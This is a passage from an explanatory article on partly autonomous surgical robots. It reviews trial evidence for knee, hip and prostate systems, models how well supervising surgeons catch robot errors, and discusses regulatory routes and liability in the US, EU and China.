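All 13 knees in the robot group came within 2° of the plan, compared with six of the 15 in the conventional group. Although the trial was small, this is strong evidence that the system followed the plan more accurately. If the two methods were equally accurate, all nine misses would fall in the conventional group by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. The robotic operations took longer, by about ten minutes according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, a later review. Cobb and colleagues noted no adverse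 effects, and knee scores in the first three months tended to be better in the robot group.

The long-term results are less certain. Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012), in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*, assessed the 11 patients left in each group after deaths and repeat operations.

| After seven years | Acrobot | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Knees in the original trial | 13 | 15 |
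| Repeat operations | 1, after an injury | 3, for pain |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Oxford knee score (12 is best) | 14 | 24 |
| Knee Society score (200 is best) | 183 | 138 |

The difference in knee scores is large, and the assessor did not know which operation each patient had received. Leaving out the three painful knees that needed repeat surgery probably made the conventional group look better than it was. But Henckel and colleagues report using a paired t-test, which suits two measurements of the same person and not two separate groups of patients, so their significance levels are doubtful. There were only four repeat operations, too few to compare the groups, since one or none would fall in the robot group about a third of the time by chance alone. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the robot.

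Mako, from the American company Stryker, works on the same principle. The surgeon holds a cutting tool on a robotic arm, and the arm resists movements beyond the planned cut. The system tracks the bone, so the leg doesn't need to be fixed in a frame. Early evidence was mostly about accuracy. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes a pilot study in which the typical error in the slope of the shinbone cut was 1.9° in 31 patients who had robotic surgery and 3.1° in 27 who had manual surgery. *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) reports a randomised trial in 139 patients, which also found more accurate implant placement with robotic surgery, as well as advantages in how patients walked.

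The largest test of whether patients benefit is the RACER-Knee trial of total knee replacement, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026. At ten British hospitals, 33 surgeons operated on 339 patients, 168 allocated to Mako and 171 to conventional instruments. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, describes unusually careful blinding, in which every patient had a CT scan and those in the conventional group received small sham cuts where the robot's tracking pins would have gone.

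The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how rarely patients notice their artificial joint in daily life. After a year it averaged 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, the score was 1.5 points higher with conventional surgery (95% confidence interval 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower). The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 12 points would matter to patients, and the interval rules out a benefit of that size from the robot. Pain and mobility were also similar between the groups.

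The robot did follow the plan more closely, missing the intended leg alignment by 2.0° on average, compared with 2.8° without it. It added 10.5 minutes and about £950 to each operation. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that the trial team will follow the patients for ten years, which could still reveal a difference in how long the implants last.

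The university also says robotic surgery is as safe as the usual approach. Sixteen patients in each group had serious adverse events, but with groups of this size, the true rate with the robot could be about six percentage points higher or lower than without it. The result is therefore reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones.

RACER-Knee comes closer than most trials to isolating the robot's effect, because both groups had the same implants, scans and rehabilitation. But it still tested planning, tracking and the boundary together. A trial of the boundary alone would use the same planning and tracked tool for every patient, and turn on the boundary's resistance for only half of them.

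Vaishya suggests that better accuracy didn't help because surgeons don't agree on the best alignment for a given patient, and carrying out an imperfect plan more precisely won't improve the result. The surgeon chose the alignment in this trial, so a better boundary could have improved only the execution. Hospitals adopted these robots before it was known whether they improved patients' results. Surgeons use robotic assistance in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

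Observational studies look more favourable to robots. Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty*, pooled 34 studies covering 68,196 partial knee replacements and found lower odds of complications with robots (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.99). The upper end of that interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference. In studies that did not assign patients at random, hospitals that own robots may also differ in their surgeons and the patients they accept.

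### Bone milling by the robot

ROBODOC was the first clinical product to cut bone automatically. Surgeons in California first used it on a patient in 1992, and German hospitals widely adopted it from 1994. The surgeon exposed the thighbone and fixed it to the robot, which then milled a cavity for the stem of a hip implant, following a plan made on a CT scan.

A randomised trial in Germany, published by Honl, Dierk and colleagues in 2003, shows that accurate milling can accompany a poor clinical result. The researchers assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to manual surgery. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon had to finish by hand. In the other 61, leg lengths were more equal and the implant stems were straighter than after manual surgery. But 11 of those 61 patients later dislocated the hip, compared with three of the 80 in the manual group. Eight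 needed another operation for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, during which surgeons found a torn tendon in one of the muscles that steady the hip.

Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage for the dislocations. A robot arm needs a clear path to the bone, and making that path seems to have injured the muscle in these operations. The operation could therefore go wrong even when the robot cut the bone exactly as planned. A surgeon watching for errors in the milling, which the robot did well, would have had no reason to press the stop button.

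Encouragingly, the surgeons could complete the operations manually after the 13 failures. They had spent years learning manual hip replacement, and a patient with a half-milled bone won't bleed to death while someone changes tools. A surgeon taking over from a robot working on an artery might lack the manual experience or the time.

Patients who blamed the robot for pain, limping or nerve damage sued German hospitals, and the hospitals eventually stopped using it. In the best-known case, decided in 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a doctor who uses a new method must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the injury was nerve damage, a known risk of hip replacement that the doctors had disclosed. The court ruled on consent and did not decide whether the robot was defective or safe.

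TSolution One descends from ROBODOC, and its knee version, which the FDA cleared in 2019, keeps the same basic division of work. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), the surgeon positions a model of the implant on a three-dimensional model of the patient's bone. The software combines this plan with a predetermined control file, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon holds a control with a stop button that latches when pressed. If the bone moves, the team can use two markers on it to realign the plan. The summary describes the surgical exposure as similar to that of traditional surgery, which is relevant given the muscle injuries with ROBODOC.

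The manufacturer tested the knee version on 115 patients at several hospitals. None had any of the seven complications that the researchers had chosen in advance. By the usual calculation, that rules out a combined rate above about 2.6% for those seven, but patients may have had other complications.

The leg alignment was more than 3° from the plan in 13.0% of patients, or about 15 of them. The researchers compared this with a rate of 32% from earlier studies of manual surgery and calculated a reduction of 59%. The trial had no manual surgery group, so differences in surgeons, patients or measurement methods could explain some of the reduction. The "submillimeter precision" described by the manufacturer also does not guarantee correct alignment. A robot can follow its path to within a fraction of a millimetre and still leave the leg misaligned if the registration is wrong, or if the surgeon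 seats the implant at a slight angle afterwards.

None of these trials compared TSolution One with Mako, so they don't show whether patients do better when the robot moves the cutter or when the surgeon does. Both robots keep to a plan that a surgeon has approved.

### Water-jet removal of prostate tissue

AquaBeam is the most important example for soft tissue. It treats an enlarged prostate, which can squeeze the tube that carries urine out of the bladder. In the standard operation, TURP, the surgeon passes an instrument up this tube and shaves away prostate tissue with an electrically heated loop. AquaBeam removes the tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water instead.

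The surgeon inserts the robot's probe and locks it to a rigid arm mounted on the bed. An ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate, and the surgeon marks on the screen which tissue to remove and which structures to spare. According to FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN170024)*, the surgeon then presses a foot pedal to start the jet. The robot turns and withdraws the nozzle to follow the marked outline. The surgeon then stops the bleeding with a heated instrument or an inflated balloon.

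Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018) compared the robotic operation with TURP in *WATER*, a randomised trial at 17 hospitals in four countries. The patients were men aged 45 to 80 with moderate to severe symptoms and a prostate of 30 to 80 ml. Of these, 116 had the robotic operation and 65 had TURP. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them afterwards knew which operation each man had received.

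| Outcome | AquaBeam | TURP |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in symptom score at 6 months (scale of 0 to 35) | 16.9 | 15.1 |
| Main safety outcome at 3 months | 26% | 42% |
| Complications needing drugs, a procedure or more | 20% | 23% |
| Loss of ejaculation, sexually active men | 10% | 36% |
| Fall in haemoglobin (g/dl) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Blood transfusions | 1 man | None |
| Time spent cutting | 4 min | 27 min |
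| Whole operation | 33 min | 36 min |

The trial showed that the robot was not meaningfully worse than TURP at relieving symptoms, which was its aim. The main safety outcome combined complications that needed treatment with milder ones that caused lasting disability. Complications that needed treatment were about equally common in both groups, but the milder ones affected 7% of men after AquaBeam and 25% after TURP. These figures match the number of men whose semen flowed backwards into the bladder (eight after AquaBeam and 16 after TURP). AquaBeam's overall safety advantage therefore comes almost entirely from reducing this one side effect, which matters to many men. The robot did not make the operation safer in general, and men treated with it lost more blood.

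The benefit was greatest in larger prostates. Among men with more than 50 ml of tissue, 20% had a safety event after AquaBeam and 46% after TURP.

Automation made the cutting much faster but hardly shortened the operation. Everything apart from cutting took about 29 minutes with AquaBeam and eight with TURP, because the AquaBeam team had to position the equipment, map the prostate, draw the plan and control the bleeding. A surgeon can probably also watch closely for four minutes of cutting more easily than for the hour that STAR took to sew a pig's bowel, though the trial didn't measure this.

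The trial compared two complete treatments, so it can't show that autonomy caused the difference. Gilling and colleagues suggest that men kept normal ejaculation because the programmed outline avoided the tissue around the ejaculatory ducts, and they attribute the ejaculation problems after TURP to heat. But the surgeon drew that outline, and the water jet would also stay cool if steered by hand. To measure how much the automatic movement adds, surgeons would have to steer the same jet by hand along the same outline. Procept supported the preparation of the paper, and several of the researchers had financial ties to the company. However, 14 of the 17 hospitals had never used the robot before, which makes it less likely that the results depended on a few experts.

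Three years after treatment, symptom scores were still 14.4 points lower with AquaBeam and 13.9 points lower with TURP, according to *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction*. More men needed retreatment after AquaBeam (4.3% compared with 1.5%), but these rates represent about five men and one man, too few to separate from chance. Ultrasound at three months had shown that AquaBeam shrank the prostate by 31% and TURP by 44%, so later trials should check for tissue regrowth.

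Two further studies had no comparison group. *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms*, a manufacturer-sponsored trial, tested the robot on 101 men with much larger prostates, and about 3% needed repeat surgery within three years. In an Italian study of roughly 220 men, *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* (2026), minor complications affected 20.2%, two men needed transfusions and none needed repeat prostate surgery.

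One man in the Italian study had a serious rectal injury while the team was inserting the ultrasound probe, because he had an unrecognised anatomical abnormality. The jet was not involved, but AquaBeam surgery requires the probe to image the prostate, so this injury is a risk of the robotic operation, just as muscle damage was with ROBODOC.

### Hair follicles, biopsies and cameras

ARTAS iX removes hair follicles from the back of the scalp for a doctor to transplant. The software identifies each follicle, lines up the cutting tool with the angle of the hair, and corrects for movements of the patient's head. A frame holds the skin taut and carries markers that the cameras follow. The robot makes many more decisions than TSolution One because it has to choose and aim again for every follicle. Each decision matters little, since a bad cut ruins only one graft. A level 3 grade for this robot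 is therefore weak evidence of readiness for tasks where one mistake can be fatal.

The biopsy robot is at level 3 for a different reason. It does more of the planning than AquaBeam and less of the physical work. Its software proposes where to take samples, and the robot positions a guide and a stopper that limit the needle's direction and depth. The doctor can change the plan and inserts the needle by hand.

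Automatic camera control is the oldest commercial form of assistance. The first surgical robot that the FDA cleared, AESOP in 1993, only held and moved a camera. Senhance can move its camera automatically or in response to the surgeon's eyes, while the surgeon teleoperates the instruments. Its level 2 grade therefore describes the camera and the software around it, since the instruments have no autonomy. Maestro, from the French-American company Moon Surgical, brings camera assistance to ordinary keyhole surgery. Its two bedside arms hold the camera and a retracting instrument, and optional software lets the camera follow the surgeon's tools.

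The laboratory trials described earlier found that automatic cameras reduce workload and interruptions, but this does not mean that patients benefit. A camera that drifts off target usually delays the operation by a few seconds, so a trial would need very many patients to detect any effect on complications. Operating time would be a more realistic outcome to measure.

### What adverse-event reports can reveal

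Trials of a few hundred patients miss rare failures, so regulators also rely on reports from ordinary use. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals have narrower duties to report. Anyone can search the resulting database.

These reports are useful for showing that a particular failure is possible. If several hospitals describe an arm that moves after the surgeon has pressed stop, engineers have something to investigate even if nobody was hurt. But the reports are a poor guide to how often a failure happens, because the database doesn't contain the number of operations. Twenty reports could come from 1,000 operations or from 100,000. Hospitals also fail to report many events, while publicity or a lawsuit can produce a sudden rise in reports about an old problem. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the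 injury.

The biggest gap in reports on partly autonomous robots is who was in control. A report may describe a cut in the wrong place but not whether the surgeon or the software was moving the tool, or whether the surgeon tried to intervene. Successful rescues are even harder to find. If the robot stops halfway through milling and the surgeon finishes by hand without harming the patient, the hospital may see no reason to report it. Measuring how much protection a supervising surgeon provides would require counting these cases. The German hip trial could give a figure of 13 in 74 only because its researchers recorded every attempt.

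A useful record would include which mode the robot was in, who noticed the problem, how long the takeover took and what the surgeon did next. Surgical robots already log much of this.

### A fixed plan, a still target and a narrow task

The machines that cut human tissue by themselves follow a plan that a person settles before the cutting starts. TSolution One follows a control file, AquaBeam follows an outline that the surgeon drew a few minutes earlier, and an eye laser follows its settings. The robot doesn't have to tell structures apart while it works. ARTAS is a partial exception because it picks follicles as it goes, but it makes only one kind of choice.

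The tissue also stays where the plan expects it, or the robot can detect when it has moved. Bone keeps its shape, and in laser eye surgery the surgeon docks the eye to the laser. The prostate is soft, but it lies deep in the pelvis around a probe that the surgeon has locked in place, and the surgeon can watch the cutting on ultrasound. Much of the engineering that made these robots usable went into clamps, frames and markers, with comparatively little going into decision-making.

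The robot performs one step of the operation, often for a few minutes, and people do the rest. Surgeons expose the bone before TSolution One mills it, and they fit the implant afterwards. They also stop the bleeding after AquaBeam has finished. The ROBODOC trial and the rectal injury in Italy suggest that these surrounding steps deserve as much scrutiny as the automatic one.

Clipping a cystic duct is just as narrow a task, but the other two conditions are much harder to meet because the duct moves whenever someone pulls on the gallbladder, and the plan has to change with it. SRT-H succeeded on eight excised gallbladders, in a setting closer to a clamped thighbone than to a living abdomen.

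## Why assisted designs reach patients before fully autonomous ones

Robots already cut bone and prostate tissue in hospitals while a surgeon supervises, but none operates on patients without one. People who expect supervised robots to stay ahead usually give some or all of these reasons:

- A supervising surgeon catches some of the robot's errors.
- A robot that does one small task needs less testing than one that does a whole operation.
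- Regulators have already authorised similar machines.
- If a patient comes to harm, a known person is responsible.
- Hospitals can buy and learn one function at a time.

These points could all be true without explaining why supervised robots came first. Apparently no company has asked a regulator to authorise a robot that operates without a surgeon, so regulators have never had to refuse one. Developers may not have built one that works well enough, or may not want to build one. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that Axel Krieger, who created STAR, intends autonomous robots to work alongside surgeons, not replace them.

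### What a supervising surgeon adds

Suppose a robot makes a harmful error in one operation out of 100, and the supervising surgeon catches 90% of these errors in time. If e is the robot's error rate and c is the share of errors the surgeon catches, the share of patients harmed is

h = e × (1 − c) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one patient in 1,000. A robot working alone would have to err only once in 1,000 operations to be as safe. As calculated earlier, showing that takes about 3,000 operations without a failure, compared with about 300 for an error rate of one in 100. On these figures, the surgeon's presence makes a robot acceptable that is ten times less reliable, and the developer can test it on a tenth as many cases.

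The advantage shrinks quickly if the surgeon catches fewer errors.

| Errors the surgeon catches | Patients harmed | Failure-free cases needed to show the same rate for a robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| None | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The same robot harms five times as many patients when surgeons catch 50% of its errors as when they catch 90%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often surgeons cause the same injury without the robot. If they injure one patient in 500, the supervised robot is safer only if surgeons catch more than 80% of its errors.

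A catch rate of 50% is not especially pessimistic. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even the most experienced radiologists graded correctly less than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. Surgeons watching a tool move may catch more errors, but nobody has measured whether they do.

Measuring the catch rate on patients would take almost as many operations as supervision was supposed to make unnecessary. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons catch at least 90% of errors, a study would need to observe surgeons catching 29 errors in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A robot that errs once in 100 operations would take about 2,900 operations to make 29 errors, compared with the 3,000 that supervision was meant to avoid. Supervision therefore greatly reduces the number of operations needed only if researchers measure the catch rate on simulators or recordings,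 where they can stage the errors.

The formula also treats e and c as independent, but they probably aren't, because a surgeon has less reason to watch a robot that rarely fails. If a software update cut the robot's errors from one in 100 to one in 500, but the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the share of patients harmed would stay at one in 1,000 (0.002 × 0.5). The developer could truthfully report a fivefold improvement in reliability that had not made patients any safer.

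Surgeons may miss the most dangerous errors far more often than an overall catch rate suggests. Suppose a robot makes an error in one operation in 100, and every error the surgeon misses injures the patient. If 80% of the errors are visible, such as a drifting tool, surgeons catch 95% of them. The other 20% are misidentified ducts that also look right to the surgeon, and only 20% of these are caught. The overall catch rate is then 80%, so one patient in 500 is injured, and four out of five injuries come from misidentified ducts. A study that tested surgeons only on drifting tools would predict one injury in 2,000.

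Finally, the surgeon can cause harm by taking over from a robot that is working correctly. If the surgeon takes over needlessly in 2% of error-free operations, and 5% of those takeovers injure the patient, this adds about one injury per 1,000 operations, which would double the harm in the original example. A study of supervision should therefore count needless takeovers as well as missed errors.

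### Whether a smaller task needs less proof

Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, argues that developers have less to validate when the software has a defined task and the surgeon keeps direct control. This is right about the amount of testing, since developers of a robot that only places clips don't have to show that it can sew.

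But a narrow task doesn't always mean light requirements. MIRA is a miniature, surgeon-controlled robot from the American company Virtual Incision. The FDA's order, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230025 · Virtual Incision · SAB · Feb 23, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, authorises it only for freeing the colon from surrounding tissue during keyhole removal of part of the bowel, in adults above a minimum height and weight.

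Even for this, the FDA required clinical data, animal tests for immediate and lasting tissue damage, and tests of whether people could use the controls safely. The company may supply the robot only to hospitals that run a training programme for it. It must also run another study after launch and enrol all the patients within four years of the FDA approving the study plan.

The FDA gave earlier robots broader permission. Its discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), which doesn't set policy, explains that the agency cleared them as general surgical tools for whole specialties. Manufacturers tested representative tasks, and the FDA typically didn't assess every procedure in the specialty. A surgeon controls both MIRA and da Vinci, so autonomy can't explain the difference in requirements. It probably has more to do with when each robot arrived and which existing device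 the FDA could compare it with.

Even a small task can be dangerous. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors often have time to check wrong advice from diagnostic software, while surgical tools guide irreversible actions. Closing a clip takes about a second, and closing it on the wrong duct could cause a serious injury. Limiting the robot to clipping leaves fewer things to test, but the clipping has to be just as reliable.

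### The three US routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the FDA has put surgical robots in class II, for moderate risk. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, including 44 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed.

Under 510(k), a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to the FDA discussion paper, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technological characteristics must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Bench and animal tests can be enough, so many robots reached hospitals without a clinical trial.

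The De Novo pathway is for a moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate. The FDA assesses the device's risks and sets special controls, such as the tests and training it required for MIRA. Once the FDA grants the request, other manufacturers can use the device as their predicate, so the first company bears much of the cost of establishing a new category. AquaBeam took this route in 2017. MIRA's review took more than ten months from request to decision, although the law sets a period of 120 days.

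Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and applies to class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The manufacturer can't rely on a predicate and has to show that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need PMA, and warn that the cost could keep smaller companies out. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, calls PMA "likely" at level 4 and "required" at level 5, though neither this claim nor the speculation is an FDA rule.

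Past regulatory decisions don't closely follow a device's level of autonomy. Guzman and colleagues give one example of a surgical AI product under PMA review in 2025, an imaging device that helps surgeons see whether they have removed all of a breast tumour. It moves no instrument, whereas the robots that mill bone by themselves are class II devices with 510(k) clearance. A level 4 robot for a low-risk task might therefore avoid PMA, while a level 2 robot that stitches a major artery might need it.

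### Is there a precedent for supervised autonomy?

The FDA's public description of surgical robots suggests that it has never authorised one with any autonomy. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it can't perform surgery "without direct human control". Lee and colleagues report the same requirement of direct and continuous control.

However, FDA's own database includes a category for supervised autonomy. Its *Product Classification* entry for computer-controlled orthopaedic systems describes a robotic arm that carries out surgical movements "under user supervision" while it mills the thighbone for a hip implant. These machines are in class II and use the 510(k) route. This entry contradicts the earlier description less than it seems to, because that description is mainly about minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery. Similarly, the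 claim in the 2015 paper that no robot on the market works autonomously covers only minimally invasive tasks.

The existing precedent covers only hard tissue and a plan made before the operation. A company with a robot that clips soft ducts could hardly claim the same intended use, and a moving duct raises different safety questions from a clamped bone. The company would probably need at least a De Novo classification, in which case precedent would mainly help later robots of the same kind.

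Guzman and colleagues propose three risk tiers for digital surgery, but it's unclear which tier supervised robots belong in. The moderate tier includes "semi-autonomous instruments that require human oversight", while the high tier includes "autonomous or semi-autonomous surgical systems" and anything that can start an irreversible action independently. A robot that closes a clip after the surgeon approves could fit either tier. They also place MIRA in the high tier, although a surgeon controls it. If regulators adopted these tiers as written, keeping a surgeon in charge wouldn't guarantee an easier route to approval.

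Device law may not suit robots at the highest levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues describe a concern that a robot making its own decisions would in effect be practising medicine, which the FDA generally doesn't regulate. Gumbs and colleagues cite a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* to license autonomous clinical AI and reassess it continuously, instead of approving it once as a device. No such licence exists for surgical robots, so the developer of a fully autonomous one would face unclear rules as well as a demand for more evidence.

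### When small changes add up

Relying on precedent also carries a risk. Lee and colleagues use the term "predicate creep" for a series of 510(k) clearances in which each device differs slightly from the one before, until the latest is far more complex than the first.

The FDA originally found keyhole surgery robots equivalent to devices that hold a camera. AESOP, in 1993, only moved a camera. In 1997, the agency cleared Intuitive's first system, which had a surgeon's console and two more arms for instruments, and da Vinci followed in 2000. In seven years, the category had grown from a camera holder to a machine that cuts and sews inside the abdomen, but always under the surgeon's control.

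A similar series could lead to supervised autonomy. A company might start with a camera that follows the instruments, then add a warning when the clip applier nears the main bile duct, then a force that resists the movement. Later versions might line up the applier automatically and finally close it once the surgeon presses a button. Each version looks only slightly different from the previous one, but the last robot places the clip, a step the surgeon performed with the first.

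The FDA can use the equivalence test to stop such a series by finding that a change raises different questions of safety. Closing the clip automatically should count as such a change. Earlier changes are harder to judge, for example when the robot lines up the applier so well that surgeons stop checking its position. Surgeons might then catch errors at half the previous rate, even though the hardware and stated use have hardly changed. A comparison with the previous version would not reveal this unless the manufacturer measured how surgeons supervise each version.

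### Software that changes after clearance

A manufacturer can also update an AI system without changing the robot. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on such updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The manufacturer submits a plan for future software changes with its original application. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance applies to all three routes.

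A plan has to describe the intended changes, specify how the manufacturer will test them and what results are acceptable, and assess their benefits and risks. For instance, a company could plan to retrain its duct-recognition software on images of inflamed gallbladders and release the update only if its accuracy reached a set threshold. Letting the robot, rather than the surgeon, choose where to place the clip would probably require a new application because it would change who makes the decision.

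Testing only a supervised robot's software would leave out the surgeon, who is also part of the system. If an update reduces errors but makes the remaining ones harder to see, surgeons could catch a smaller share of them. Acceptance tests should therefore include surgeons, at least for any change to what the robot does or displays.

The FDA's wider guidance on AI-enabled devices is less settled. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a January 2025 draft that covers a product's whole life, including its user interface and risk management. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still called it a draft in May 2026. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, behind its first priorities.

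### Europe, China and international standards

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, an organisation designated by a government, to assess higher-risk devices before sale. The regulation has no scale of surgical autonomy, but its Rule 22 puts treatment devices, such as closed-loop systems, in the highest class, III, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A robot that reads the camera image, decides where the duct is and clips it might therefore fall into class III even if a surgeon supervises it.

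Gumbs and colleagues object that the regulation assumes a device stays the same after certification, while a learning system may drift or retrain itself. This is less of a problem if the manufacturer freezes the robot's software between updates, as a cautious company would probably do at first.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Those overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias.

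These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer than the US rules to legally requiring human supervision, which supports the case for assisted designs. A robot that nobody could oversee would be hard to sell in Europe. But the article doesn't set a minimum rate at which surgeons must catch the robot's errors, so a manufacturer could provide a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without showing that surgeons stop the robot in time. The requirement that the robot can be stopped in a "safe state" may be harder to meet, because a robot with a needle halfway through a bowel wall can't simply switch off.

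China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, also uses three classes. It generally puts robots that operate instruments inside the body in the highest, so adding autonomy to a teleoperated one can't move it to a higher class. The regulator could still demand more evidence for an autonomous function, but a company in China has less to gain from keeping the surgeon at the controls than one in the US, where that choice might determine whether the robot needs a PMA or only a 510(k).

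The main international safety standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019. It covers "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and addresses equipment hazards, such as an arm that moves unexpectedly. Manufacturers can use compliance as part of their evidence for regulators. The standard doesn't set a minimum for how often a supervisor must catch the robot's mistakes, so a robot could meet it even if the supervising surgeon misses half of them.

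### Who is responsible for an injury

Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in teleoperated surgery. According to *In the Hands of a Robot*, a review of the legal questions, courts have mostly treated surgical robots as tools and expected the surgeon to check what they do. A supervised robot fits this pattern better than an autonomous one, which may reassure regulators and manufacturers.

In the 2025 manuscript of *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a SAGES white paper published in a journal in 2026, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues divide responsibility among developers, hospitals and surgeons. They explain that courts could hold a developer liable for a faulty design, poor testing or a failure to warn users about known limits. A hospital could be negligent if it used an unsuitable system or failed to monitor and update it. The surgeon remains the final decision-maker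 and could be negligent for following advice that a reasonable surgeon would have recognised as wrong.

Refusing the AI's advice doesn't necessarily protect the surgeon from blame. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public didn't blame doctors less for rejecting AI advice to depart from standard care. They also warn that contracts can shift the cost of an injury from the developer to the hospital. So even if it's clear who will be held responsible, that party may not be the one that could have prevented the injury.

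The main objection is that a supervisor may carry the blame without having real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 2,191 people from 78 countries read five stories about an injured patient and chose who was most responsible.

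| What happened | Blamed the surgeon | Blamed the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon operates remotely and cuts a vessel | 67.6% | Not the majority choice |
| Supervised robot misplaces a screw despite correct instructions | Not the majority choice | 63.4% |
| Robot plans and performs a hip replacement, surgeon doesn't intervene | 45.6% | Under half |
| Robot makes every decision and can't manage a complication | 33.4% | 36.7% |

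A third of people blamed the surgeon even when the robot had made all the decisions, which supports the objection. But the surgeon in that story had referred the patient for the operation, so some people may have blamed the referral. The screw example is evidence against the objection, since most people blamed the manufacturer when a supervised robot failed. However, they had read that an investigation found no fault with the surgeon's instructions, and after a real injury, whether the instructions were at fault may be in dispute.

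The survey measured the opinions of people recruited through social media and a paid online platform. US law can favour the manufacturer more than their answers suggest. Jamjoom and colleagues describe the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which limits what a patient can recover from a manufacturer that adequately informed the doctor about a device's risks.

One reply is to limit the surgeon's responsibility to what the surgeon can control. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a review of the ethics literature, describes meaningful control as the main condition for responsibility. It would be fair to hold STAR's operator responsible for approving a badly placed needle, but not for failing to stop a movement that lasts half a second. The principle is sensible, but it leaves a gap in responsibility if the manufacturer isn't liable either.

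*Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* identifies separating human error from malfunction as a central difficulty for courts. The logs suggested earlier for adverse-event reports could help courts do this if they also recorded when the error became visible. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend certifying surgeons on each AI tool and its known failure modes. Certification makes supervision more competent, but it could also make it easier to blame the surgeon for a failure too fast for anyone to stop.

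Keeping the surgeon responsible could slow adoption. The focus-group study *Surgeons' Perspectives on Liability* starts from the concern that liability risks might keep AI out of the operating room. A surgeon has little reason to use a robot that saves ten minutes if the surgeon is liable for its errors. Shared responsibility would therefore probably encourage adoption more than holding the surgeon responsible for everything.

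### Adopting one function at a time

Nordqvist argues that hospitals can assess an assistant that reduces one kind of error without waiting for a robot that plans whole operations. Surgeons can also switch the assistant off and carry on with a familiar procedure. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which has optional camera-following software, fits this pattern.

Gradual adoption lets researchers collect evidence before a mistake spreads. BJS Academy recommends starting with observation in individual hospitals, then running trials at several centres, then monitoring. But hospitals don't always wait for trial results, and they widely adopted robots for knee replacement before the RACER-Knee trial found no benefit to patients after a year. Step-by-step adoption explains how assisted robots spread, but it works as a safeguard only if someone can halt it partway.

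The steps also take money and time. Gumbs and colleagues believe most French operating rooms lack the connected equipment and data that learning systems need, although they call this an expert impression and have begun a survey to test it. Each new function also requires training, and a hospital with several partly autonomous devices would need surgeons who know how each one fails.

### Lasers, radiation and bone milling

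Several machines that act by themselves came before da Vinci, which suggests that a surgeon's hand on the tool is not the main reason for early clinical use. Doctors in Stockholm first treated patients with the Gamma Knife, which focuses radiation on a target in the brain, in the late 1960s. ROBODOC milled its first patient's thighbone in 1992. In 1995, the FDA approved an excimer laser that reshapes the front of the eye to correct short sight.

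The laser reached patients through PMA, so the strictest route can delay an automatic device without keeping it out. Developers could define success precisely, which helped the laser reach patients. The surgeon chooses a correction, the laser removes a calculated amount of tissue, and an ordinary eye test later shows how close the result is to the chosen correction.

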